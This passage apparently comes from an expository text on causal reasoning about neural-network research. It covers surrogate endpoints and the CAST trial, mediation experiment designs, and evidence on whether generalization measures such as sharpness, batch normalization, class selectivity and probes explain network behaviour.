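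The sensitivity analysis becomes useful when the group asks what sort of confounder could produce a ρ of 0.71. With one hidden confounder, ρ² is the share of the leftover variance in S that the confounder explains, multiplied by the share of the leftover variance in accuracy that it explains. Here ρ² is 0.5, and U explains half of the leftover variance in S and all of it in accuracy. A single unrecorded trait with that much influence would be surprising in a study of people. But training runs with identical settings differ mainly in their random seeds, so the variation in S and the variation in accuracy largely share a source. A hidden trait as strong as U is quite plausible there, which makes the group's finding fragile regardless of the thresholds in other studies. The calculation also covers only confounders that the method does not affect.

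### When medicine relied on the metric

Doctors face a similar problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to patients because it is quicker or cheaper to collect. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these extra beats, expecting to save lives.

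The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this expectation. Its investigators first gave the drugs openly and selected patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned those patients to continue on the drug or to take a placebo. In 1991 Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

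| | Patients | Deaths | Deaths from arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 (8.3%) | 43 |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 (3.5%) | 16 |

The drugs moved the metric, which tracked death, but they more than doubled the death rate. The excess of deaths from arrhythmia suggests that the drugs caused fatal rhythms while suppressing the harmless-looking extra beats.

A machine learning group that has measured accuracy already knows whether its method helps, so it can't make quite this mistake. The risk comes when someone accepts the mechanism claim without testing it and designs the next method to raise S, or uses S to choose between methods without measuring accuracy.

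In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate is safe to use: a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for its effect on the true outcome. The central condition is that once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The metric in the example with U fails Prentice's condition, because the method still adds four points among runs with the same S. The metric that was only a rescaled copy of accuracy passes and would be a perfect surrogate under any method, but nobody could improve a network by changing it. Checking the condition requires data on the true outcome, and a surrogate that passes for one treatment can fail for another.

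In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele analyzed the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen because of confounding between the surrogate and the outcome, or because the treatment has a harmful direct effect on the outcome, which probably explains the result in CAST. It can also happen without either, when the people whose surrogate the treatment changes are not the people whom a better surrogate helps.

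Suppose there are two equally common kinds of training run, and the method has no direct effect on accuracy:

| Kind of run | Method's effect on S | Effect of +0.1 in S on accuracy | Method's effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −1 point | −4 points |
| B | 0 | +3 points | 0 |
| Average | +0.2 | +1 point | −2 points |

On average, the method raises S by 0.2, and raising S by 0.1 adds a point of accuracy. Both effects are causal, but the method lowers accuracy by two points because it raises S only in the runs where higher S reduces accuracy. Multiplying the two average effects would give a gain of two points. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and here the covariance of the two effects across runs is −4. Imai's lecture slides, *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, give a case where both average effects are +0.2 and the average indirect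 effect is −0.2.

### Experiments on the mediator

This possibility complicates Spencer, Zanna and Fong's otherwise sensible argument that experiments are often better than measured mediation for studying psychological processes. In a causal chain design, a researcher shows in one experiment that the treatment changes the mediator, and in another that changing the mediator changes the outcome. Because the researcher assigns the mediator in the second experiment, U no longer confounds its effect on the outcome. But a group that did both experiments on the runs in the last table would find two positive effects and conclude that its method helps through S.

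Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, welcomed the move toward experiments but warned that even experiments leave threats to inference that arise mainly in mediation analysis. They concluded that learning about mediators is far harder than earlier research had suggested. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) also argue that a single study can rarely settle a question about process.

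Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto accept much of this criticism but propose designs that combine the experiments. In their parallel design, researchers split the units at random between two experiments. They randomize only the treatment in the first, and both the treatment and the mediator in the second. The indirect effect is the total effect from the first experiment minus the direct effect from the second. In the example with U, the method would still add six points at every assigned value of S, so the indirect effect would be zero.

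The subtraction requires the direct effect to be the same at every level of the mediator for each unit, not just on average. Imai and colleagues doubt that this holds in one natural application, a study in which researchers used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a region of the brain while people decided whether to accept an offer of money. Altering the activity had less effect when the offer was fair than when it was unfair.

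Their crossover design avoids this requirement by using each unit twice. The researcher applies one treatment and records the mediator, then applies the other treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. The first round can affect how people respond in the second, but a machine learning group can restart training from the same seed. It could train a baseline network, record its S, and then train with the new method while holding S at that value. If the gain is still six points, none of it depended on the change in S.

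Both designs assume that a unit responds the same way to a given value of the mediator whether the experimenter sets that value or it arises naturally. Imai and colleagues write that the importance of this assumption "cannot be overstated". If the group holds S down by adding a penalty to the training loss, and the penalty also interferes with learning, accuracy will fall and it will look as though the method had improved accuracy through S when it had not.

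## Do measures of generalization explain why networks generalize?

Large networks usually have enough parameters to memorize their training data, even when the labels are random. Yet when the labels are real, the same networks often do well on new data. To explain this, researchers have proposed dozens of measures computed from a trained network and its training data, without test data. A higher value should go with a larger generalization gap. Several groups have tested these measures on roughly 10,000 networks at a time.

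Many of these measures come from generalization bounds, which are proven upper limits on a network's test error. Jiang and colleagues point out that almost all of the bounds are vacuous for current networks. A guarantee that the error is below 300%, for example, holds for any network. The proofs therefore don't settle the causal question, and researchers have had to check whether the measures track the gap in practice.

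### What the measures compute

Norm-based measures are based on the size of a network's weights. The simplest is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input, so the product of the spectral norms limits how much the whole network can amplify a small change. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Some versions of these measures divide by the margin, the gap between the score for the correct class and the next highest score. The idea is that a network with small weights computes a simpler function and is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

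Sharpness measures record how much the training loss L rises when the weights w change slightly. A common version takes the worst case over all changes δ up to some size ρ:

sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w)

Other versions average over random changes, or use the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. A minimum with low sharpness is called flat. If new data shift the loss surface a little, a network at a flat minimum should still have a low loss.

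PAC-Bayes measures come from theorems about randomly drawn networks. A researcher chooses one distribution over the weights before seeing the data and another after training, and the bound grows with the difference between them. Researchers often center the first distribution on the initial weights w₀ and the second on the trained weights w, and give both Gaussian noise of size σ. The measure is then the square root of an expression whose main term is

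‖w − w₀‖² / (4σ²m)

where m is the number of training examples. They set σ to the largest noise that keeps the training error within 10%. The measure therefore combines a norm with a kind of sharpness, and is low when the weights have moved little and can tolerate a lot of noise.

### The same network with a different score

Some measures can change while the network's predictions stay the same. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs v × max(0, ux) and should output 1 when x is 1. The loss is (uv − 1)², so every pair of positive weights with uv = 1 fits perfectly and computes the same function. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is 2(u² + v²) at these points. It is 4 when u = v = 1 and about 200 when u = 10 and v = 0.1.

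Reparameterization changes a network's weights without changing its function. It can therefore intervene on raw curvature while leaving accuracy the same, which shows that raw curvature can't affect accuracy by itself. A property that raw curvature measures badly might still affect accuracy. Adaptive sharpness is meant to capture such a property by limiting each weight's change in proportion to that weight's size. If two networks differ in weights u and v but compute the same function through the same product uv, changing u and v by given percentages has the same effect on uv in both, so both get the same score. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness also has this invariance in standard image networks.

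### Ten thousand image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters, including depth, width and learning rate, using three values for each. They trained a network with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total and tested over 40 measures on them. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss would have predicted which networks generalized better.

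They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs that the measure and the gap put in the same order − pairs they put in opposite orders) / all pairs

Like an ordinary correlation, τ can be high because of a single confounder. Jiang and colleagues consider a measure that tracks depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth, which would score a fairly high 0.362 on their networks. They therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, averaged the results for each hyperparameter, and then averaged over all seven. This final average, Ψ, is only 0.11 for the depth measure.

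| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap plus random noise of two points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Sharpness did best, and the version that adjusts for weight size scored higher on Ψ than the noisy copy of the true generalization gap. The spectral measure ranked networks in the opposite order from the one its theory predicts, partly because of dropout, which switches off random units during training. More dropout usually shrank the gap, but it was also associated with larger norms.

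Ψ tests whether a measure predicts the effect of changing one hyperparameter. This is harder than predicting which networks in a mixed collection will do well, but it is still prediction. Holding the other six hyperparameters fixed removes their influence, but the seventh can still affect both the measure and the gap. In the eight invented runs, every method run has higher S and accuracy than every baseline run. If only the training method varies, S gets a perfect score, even in the model where S has no effect on accuracy. Jiang and colleagues called Ψ only a "small step" toward capturing causal relationships.

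### A test meant to approach causation

Jiang and colleagues also proposed a conditional-independence test, adapted from an algorithm that infers causal graphs from data. For a pair of networks, let A record which one has the higher value of the measure and B which one has the larger gap. Mutual information is a quantity that is zero when knowing A gives no help in predicting B. The test calculates it among pairs whose values of certain hyperparameters, U, are known:

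I(A; B | U) = Σ p(u) Σ p(a, b | u) log [p(a, b | u) / (p(a | u) p(b | u))]

The first sum runs over the values of U and the second over the outcomes of A and B. Dividing by the uncertainty in B given U puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The test repeats this for every choice of up to two hyperparameters and keeps the lowest result. A score of zero means some choice of hyperparameters accounts for the whole association, so there is no reason to draw an arrow from the measure to the gap. A higher score is supposed to make that arrow more likely.

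Sharpness relative to weight size scored highest among the measures in the table, at 0.054. The spectral measure came second at 0.036, ahead of the path norm at 0.024, even though its relationship with generalization consistently ran in the wrong direction, because mutual information ignores direction.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict generalization. The contest ranked entries by a score similar to the test's, to ensure that a measure was "causally informative". Two of the organizers were also among the test's critics.

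Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that when two hyperparameters are known, the others can still act as confounders. Suppose three hyperparameters each take the value 0 or 1, and the measure and the gap both equal their sum, but the measure has no effect on the gap. When any two hyperparameters are known, the third still changes both the measure and the gap, so the test finds a strong association.

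Conditioning on too few hyperparameters can produce a false causal arrow, but conditioning on all of them can hide a real one. Each group then contains only one kind of network, so there is nothing to compare and the mutual information is zero whether or not the measure matters. Similarly, in the invented runs, once we know which runs used the new method, S doesn't help predict accuracy any further, even in the model where S causes the whole gain.

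### Looking for the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues proposed a different standard, robustness across environments. They defined an environment as a change to one hyperparameter with everything else fixed, such as going from depth 2 to depth 3 at a given width, learning rate, dataset and training set size. They trained ten networks at each setting and calculated the sign error, the share of comparisons in which the measure wrongly predicted which network would have the larger generalization gap. They then took the highest sign error across all environments. A measure that is always right in nine environments and always wrong in a tenth has an average error of 10% but a worst-case error of 100%.

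They applied this to 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure was wrong every time in at least one environment. Some did much better over a limited range. On a dataset of house numbers, for instance, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth they could test. Changes in width revealed little because they barely affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 width environments had differences large enough to stand out from random variation.

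This is a test of prediction, and Dziugaite and colleagues say they are not trying to identify causes. Their example of a useful measure that isn't a cause comes from the support vector machine, a classifier that picks the smallest weight vector able to separate two classes by a set margin. The size of that vector gives a valid bound on the classifier's error, but it can't affect the error, because doubling the weights after training changes no classification. The size is informative because easier data lead the algorithm to a smaller vector.

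A measure can fail the test and still have a causal effect on accuracy. Suppose a change in depth lowers sharpness, which adds one point of accuracy, but also reduces accuracy by three points in some other way. Accuracy falls by two points while sharpness improves, so the sign error is 100% even though lower sharpness helps. Failure in the worst case does rule out the claim that the measure alone determines which settings generalize better. Many researchers studying these measures have hoped to establish that claim, but a claim about one method's mechanism can be true without it.

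### Fractal dimension and the learning rate

Fractal dimension, which measures how intricate a path the weights trace late in training, can predict the generalization gap less well than the training settings do. Tan and colleagues trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes. For a seven-layer network classifying handwritten digits, the rank correlation between fractal dimension and the gap was 0.78. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, which a researcher knows before training starts, had a correlation of −0.98.

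At most batch sizes, learning rate could explain the correlation between the gap and the standard version of the measure. Another version compares weights by their losses on the training examples. In the seven-layer digit network, its partial correlation with the gap, given the learning rate, was positive at every batch size, from 0.30 to 0.82. In a five-layer network predicting house prices, the overall correlation was 0.78, but the partial correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.06. Negative values mean that a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

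Tan and colleagues also used the conditional-independence test. On the digits, they found no significant dependence between dimension and gap in 20 of 24 tests. This doesn't show independence, since a test can miss a real relationship. Some of these results conflict with the partial correlations. In the seven-layer network at a batch size of 121, the loss-based version had a partial correlation of 0.69 but no significant dependence, possibly because partial correlation removes only a straight-line effect of learning rate on the ranks, while the other test compares networks with exactly the same learning rate.

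They then varied the starting weights, which earlier studies had left alone. They trained networks to memorize random labels, then trained them on the real labels starting from those weights. Networks trained this way still fit the training data but generalize poorly, so their fractal dimension should have been higher than usual. It was higher for one image network, but lower for another and for the five-layer digit network. Changing the starting weights is a harder test of prediction than changing the learning rate again, but it does not change the dimension directly.

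### When flatter networks do worse

By 2023, sharpness was the leading candidate for explaining generalization, and researchers had answered the objection about reparameterization with adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger, newer networks. Among 56 image classifiers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, depending on how they scaled the networks' outputs.

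"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" reports that sharpness mainly tracked training settings such as the learning rate. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter, or less sharp, networks. They also often improve generalization when a network trains from scratch, so flatness looks helpful. But when an existing model is fine-tuned on a new task, a high learning rate can damage its useful features. Among 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual kinds of image, such as sketches. A confounder that helps in one setting and hurts in the other would produce both patterns even if flatness had no effect.

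Pooling networks trained with different data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) also changed the correlation. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 smaller networks of a standard type, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks that shared the same augmentation. Across all 200 networks, the correlation was 0.30 with one way of scaling the outputs and −0.36 with another.

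The term "sharpness" can also cover quite different properties. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, for a simple linear model with two layers of weights, a suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the sizes of the model's coefficients, while the worst-case version equals the size of the largest coefficient. The sum is a good guide to generalization when only a few inputs matter, and the largest coefficient is a better guide when many inputs matter about equally, so neither can be the right measure for all data.

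Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, repeated the broad comparison with more than 40 measures and over 10,000 training configurations. They also tested networks on data that broke the usual assumption, called IID, that training and test data come from the same distribution. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, higher sharpness mostly went with a larger gap, including on corrupted images, but for fine-tuned networks tested on images from a new source, it went with a smaller gap.

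Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already sits in a broad flat region, and that adapting well may mean moving to a sharper point inside it. That is plausible, but the two sets of experiments used different data, networks and training procedures, so the reversal could have other causes. They describe their analysis as "fundamentally correlational". Their results are good evidence against using sharpness as an all-purpose predictor, but they don't establish whether sharpness has an effect in either setting.

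### Large changes in the measure, small changes in error

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, looked for changes that alter a measure but barely affect test error. They trained a large ResNet on pictures of clothing. With a standard optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), the path norm was around 100,000 for small training sets. Switching to Adam, a popular alternative, reduced it to around 0.1, and cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold returned it to 100,000 or more. With Adam, the path norm also kept rising after the network had classified every training image correctly.

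A measure can also be too stable. One of the most respected measures, based on PAC-Bayes, varied much less with the optimizer, but its values were almost the same for datasets that clearly differ in difficulty: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the optimizer, so it can't explain why one optimizer generalizes better than another.

Changing the optimizer only tests whether the path norm predicts generalization, because it alters many other things too. Zhang and Louis also have a cleaner manipulation. In networks with normalization layers, multiplying certain weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. They prove that ordinary training matches, step by step, a run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and a second setting changes to compensate. The two runs compute the same function throughout, but the weights can grow enormously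 in one of them. Measures that depend on the size of the weights grow too, while test error stays the same. Like the example with two weights, this rules out the size itself as a cause of generalization.

One objection is that the choice of optimizer often affects generalization, so a good measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree, and criticize only measures that change a lot when the predictions and test error barely change. They prefer measures of the function a network computes to measures of its weights. Their own measure is based on the probability that random weights would fit the training set. It tracked the difficulty of the datasets well, but by design it can't reflect the effect of the optimizer, so it can't support a claim that a new training method works by changing the measure's value.

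### Was sharpness just badly defined?

Perhaps flatness matters and earlier studies measured it poorly. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that what counts is how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. For one layer of a network, they divide each eigenvalue of the Hessian by the total to get shares pᵢ, and compute the Rényi entropy:

H = [1/(1 − α)] × log Σ pᵢ^α

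Rényi sharpness is −H, where H is the Rényi entropy of the Hessian eigenvalues, each taken as a share of their total. The parameter α controls how much weight the largest shares receive. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which leaves their shares unchanged, so the measure passes the reparameterization test. However, it departs from the original idea of flatness because it ignores the overall size of the curvature. With two directions, curvatures of 100 and 100 get the same score as curvatures of 1 and 1.

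The correlations are much higher than those for older measures. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Kendall's τ with the generalization gap was between 0.59 and 0.78 for individual layers and 0.48 for the whole network. Nine other measures scored between −0.25 and 0.20 on the same networks. But Zhang and colleagues tried several values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which tends to inflate the result. They also searched over 13 settings for some of the other measures, so the comparison is less unfair than it would otherwise be.

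These results contradict the claim that sharpness predicts poorly, at least for the networks in the study, but they don't rule out confounding. Zhang and colleagues created the differences between networks by changing the learning rate, the optimizer and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Any of these could affect both the evenness of the curvature and the gap, just as the learning rate seems to affect both adaptive sharpness and the gap.

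### Does training for flatness settle it?

People who believe that flatness causes generalization have better evidence than correlations. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method that looks for flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Zhang and colleagues compared SAM and several variants, including one based on Rényi sharpness, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100 and a third image dataset. Every variant raised average accuracy in every comparison they reported. On CIFAR-100, for example:

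| Network | Ordinary training | SAM | Rényi variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 69.12% | 70.53% | 70.91% |
| ResNet-56 | 72.60% | 74.86% | 75.71% |
| WideResNet | 81.47% | 83.55% | 83.67% |

Researchers designed SAM to reduce sharpness before they knew it would improve accuracy. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a correlation found afterward, and it would be a coincidence if flatness had nothing to do with the gains. Several variants also work, which adds a little support, but they all share the basic step of perturbing the weights, so they are not independent tests.

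An experiment that compares SAM with ordinary training changes the training method, not just flatness. SAM changes the gradient at every step, which could improve what the network learns in some other way and make the minimum flatter as a side effect. The Rényi variant is even less direct because it replaces the curvatures with squared gradients to save computation.

In the same paper, the kind of sharpness that SAM targets had a τ of −0.40 with the generalization gap for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and −0.25 for ResNet-34, so sharper networks tended to generalize better. Yet SAM supplied most of the improvement in the table on that dataset. The accuracy figures are consistent with two explanations. Flatness may cause the gains, in which case the learning rate and other settings must have hidden its effect in the correlations, or SAM may work in some other way.

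A failure would also have been hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why penalizing a measure might not help even if the measure matters. The penalty could make training harder, so that the network never reaches a low value, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low, so that the penalty adds little.

SAM's success is good evidence that training networks to withstand small changes in their weights improves accuracy, and weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. Even if flatness explains SAM's gains, it may not explain why networks trained without SAM differ in accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned identically except for the random seed. The copies' error rates ranged from about 45% to 95% on one set of unusual test sentences, but the correlation between sharpness and error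 was not above 0.04 on any of the tests.

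## What happened when researchers changed the supposed cause inside the network?

A direct test changes the supposed cause and as little else as possible, which a comparison of SAM with ordinary training does not do. Researchers have run such tests on several well-known explanations by adding noise to activations, penalizing a property during training, or deleting information or components from a trained network. Some explanations failed, and others held only for a narrower outcome than researchers had thought.

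### Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

For each unit in a network (an artificial neuron, or a group that shares weights), batch normalization takes the activations x over a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) argued in *Batch Normalization* that internal covariate shift slows training because each layer must keep adjusting as updates to earlier layers change the distribution of its inputs. If so, making that distribution more stable should speed up training.

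They had little direct evidence for this explanation. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with and without batch normalization, and plotted how the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer changed during training. With batch normalization, the inputs were more stable and the network was more accurate.

Ioffe and Szegedy had much better evidence that batch normalization itself works. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their standard network took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalization cut this to 13.3 million. With a learning rate five times higher and several other changes, the normalized network took 2.1 million. A version with sigmoid activation functions, which are hard to train in deep networks, reached 69.8%, while the same kind of network without batch normalization never did better than chance.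 Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that this verified the role of internal covariate shift, but they had changed the training method, not just the shift.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues kept batch normalization but reintroduced the shift. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the activations just after each normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean, and its distribution changed at every training step, so the next layer's inputs kept shifting. The invented group could run an equivalent test by training with the new method while forcing S back down to 0.40 or lower.

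Without noise, batch normalization raised test accuracy from 80% to 83% and made training much faster. With noise added, the batch-normalized network still trained almost as well, and much better than the network without batch normalization. Its activations were less stable than those of either of the other networks, so batch normalization doesn't need stable activations to improve training.

When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the network without batch normalization, it failed to train, so the experiment does not show that shifting inputs are harmless. Batch normalization may help a network cope with shifting inputs even though it doesn't work by preventing them. For instance, each later normalization layer subtracts some of the shift that the noise introduced.

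The researchers also tried a definition of internal covariate shift that is closer to the training process. Let G be the gradient for one layer's weights, and G′ the same gradient after the earlier layers have updated. The shift is the size of G − G′, or how much the layer's best next step changes because of the earlier layers' updates. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had about as much shift as those without it, or more. In a 25-layer network with no activation functions, ordinary training produced almost no shift, while batch normalization left G and G′ nearly uncorrelated. Lipton and Steinhardt had complained that nobody specified how to measure internal covariate shift, and whether batch normalization reduces it turned out to depend on the measure.

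Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss surface smoother, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. They supported part of this explanation with a proof. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's outputs over a batch of m examples, ĝ the same gradient after adding batch normalization, and ŷ the standardized outputs. Then

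‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [‖g‖² − (Σg)²/m − (g·ŷ)²/m]

The expression in brackets is at most ‖g‖², so the loss gets no steeper when γ ≤ σ. Other ways of normalizing activations also smoothed the loss surface and sped up training, even though they made the distributions shift more.

The noise experiment is better evidence against the old explanation than for the new one. The proof and measurements show that batch normalization changes smoothness, and there are good theoretical reasons to expect a smoother surface to make training easier, but no experiment in the study changed smoothness alone to test this.

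Later theoretical work supports the link between normalization and smoothness. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalization can greatly reduce how sharply the loss changes, but *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) describes a full theory of batch normalization's stabilizing effect as an open problem. Textbooks differ in how they explain batch normalization. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports the argument that smoothing is a better explanation than internal covariate shift, but calls the two views complementary. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces batch normalization as a way to resolve internal covariate shift.

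### Units that respond to one class

Researchers often explain an image classifier by pointing to units that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this property, called class selectivity, with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is its average activation across all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

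Earlier evidence was mixed on whether networks need selective units, although the fact that these units appear in trained networks without being deliberately introduced suggests that they do. In 2018, Morcos and other colleagues found that networks with more selective units generalized worse, or that the number of selective units was unrelated to generalization. Researchers who switched off units in trained networks got conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that switching off a unit after training can't show whether the network had to learn selective units.

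They instead changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = usual classification loss − α × average SI

A negative α lowers selectivity and a positive α raises it. The researchers trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting. For ResNet-18 on a smaller version of ImageNet, moving α from 0 to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy had returned to about its level at α = 0. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy had fallen to about 25%.

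In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two points.

The penalty acts on individual units, so a network could reduce it by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. The networks may therefore have kept some selectivity in combinations of units near the output.

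These results show that a network doesn't need highly selective individual units to classify images well, but they don't establish why ResNet-18 improved. Many penalties improve generalization, and this one could have changed something other than selectivity that matters for accuracy. The drop in accuracy when selectivity was increased could also come from a side effect, although Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two candidates: units that stop responding altogether and units that respond to very few images.

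A later paper, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), supports part of the original idea. It reports that selective units emerge during the first few epochs, or passes through the training data. Switching off selective units in the early and middle layers did much more damage during those epochs than later in training. When the researchers kept selectivity from rising sharply in those layers during the first epochs, training accuracy suffered. They conclude that selective units help the network learn at the start, and that those in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from that stage.

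This result is compatible with the gain in ResNet-18 because one concerns accuracy on the training data and the other concerns accuracy on new images. A penalty can lower the first while raising the second. The evidence so far better supports selectivity as an explanation of how networks begin to learn than of why a trained network is accurate.

### What a probe can read and what a model uses

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe can identify each word's part of speech, that doesn't show that the model uses parts of speech. The probe may have learned much of the task from its own training, and the model may not use all the information in its activations.

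Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on what the probe learns by itself. Their control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's tag. They subtract accuracy on the random tags from accuracy on the real ones and call the difference selectivity. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity of units in image classifiers.

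For the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units could have memorized most of its answers. On a second task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, that kind of probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

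The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger on the second, at 31.4 points.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. Activations often reveal which word they belong to, which makes the random tags easier to learn. Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes in modified forms. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation taken from a chain of thought will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled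 among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

Control tasks change the labels, not the model, so they can't show whether the model uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how much worse it performed. They trained a linear probe to read the property from BERT's last layer, deleted the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

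BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly in this test. Its accuracy after each removal is in the last two columns:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Property removed (%) | Random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
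| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

For parts of speech, the intervention supported what probing had suggested. Removing the detailed tags lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered to 92.7%. BERT therefore seems to use part-of-speech information to predict words.

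Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could identify them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, but removing information about them did not harm BERT's word predictions. This result depends partly on the test, in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as it usually is during BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.3%.

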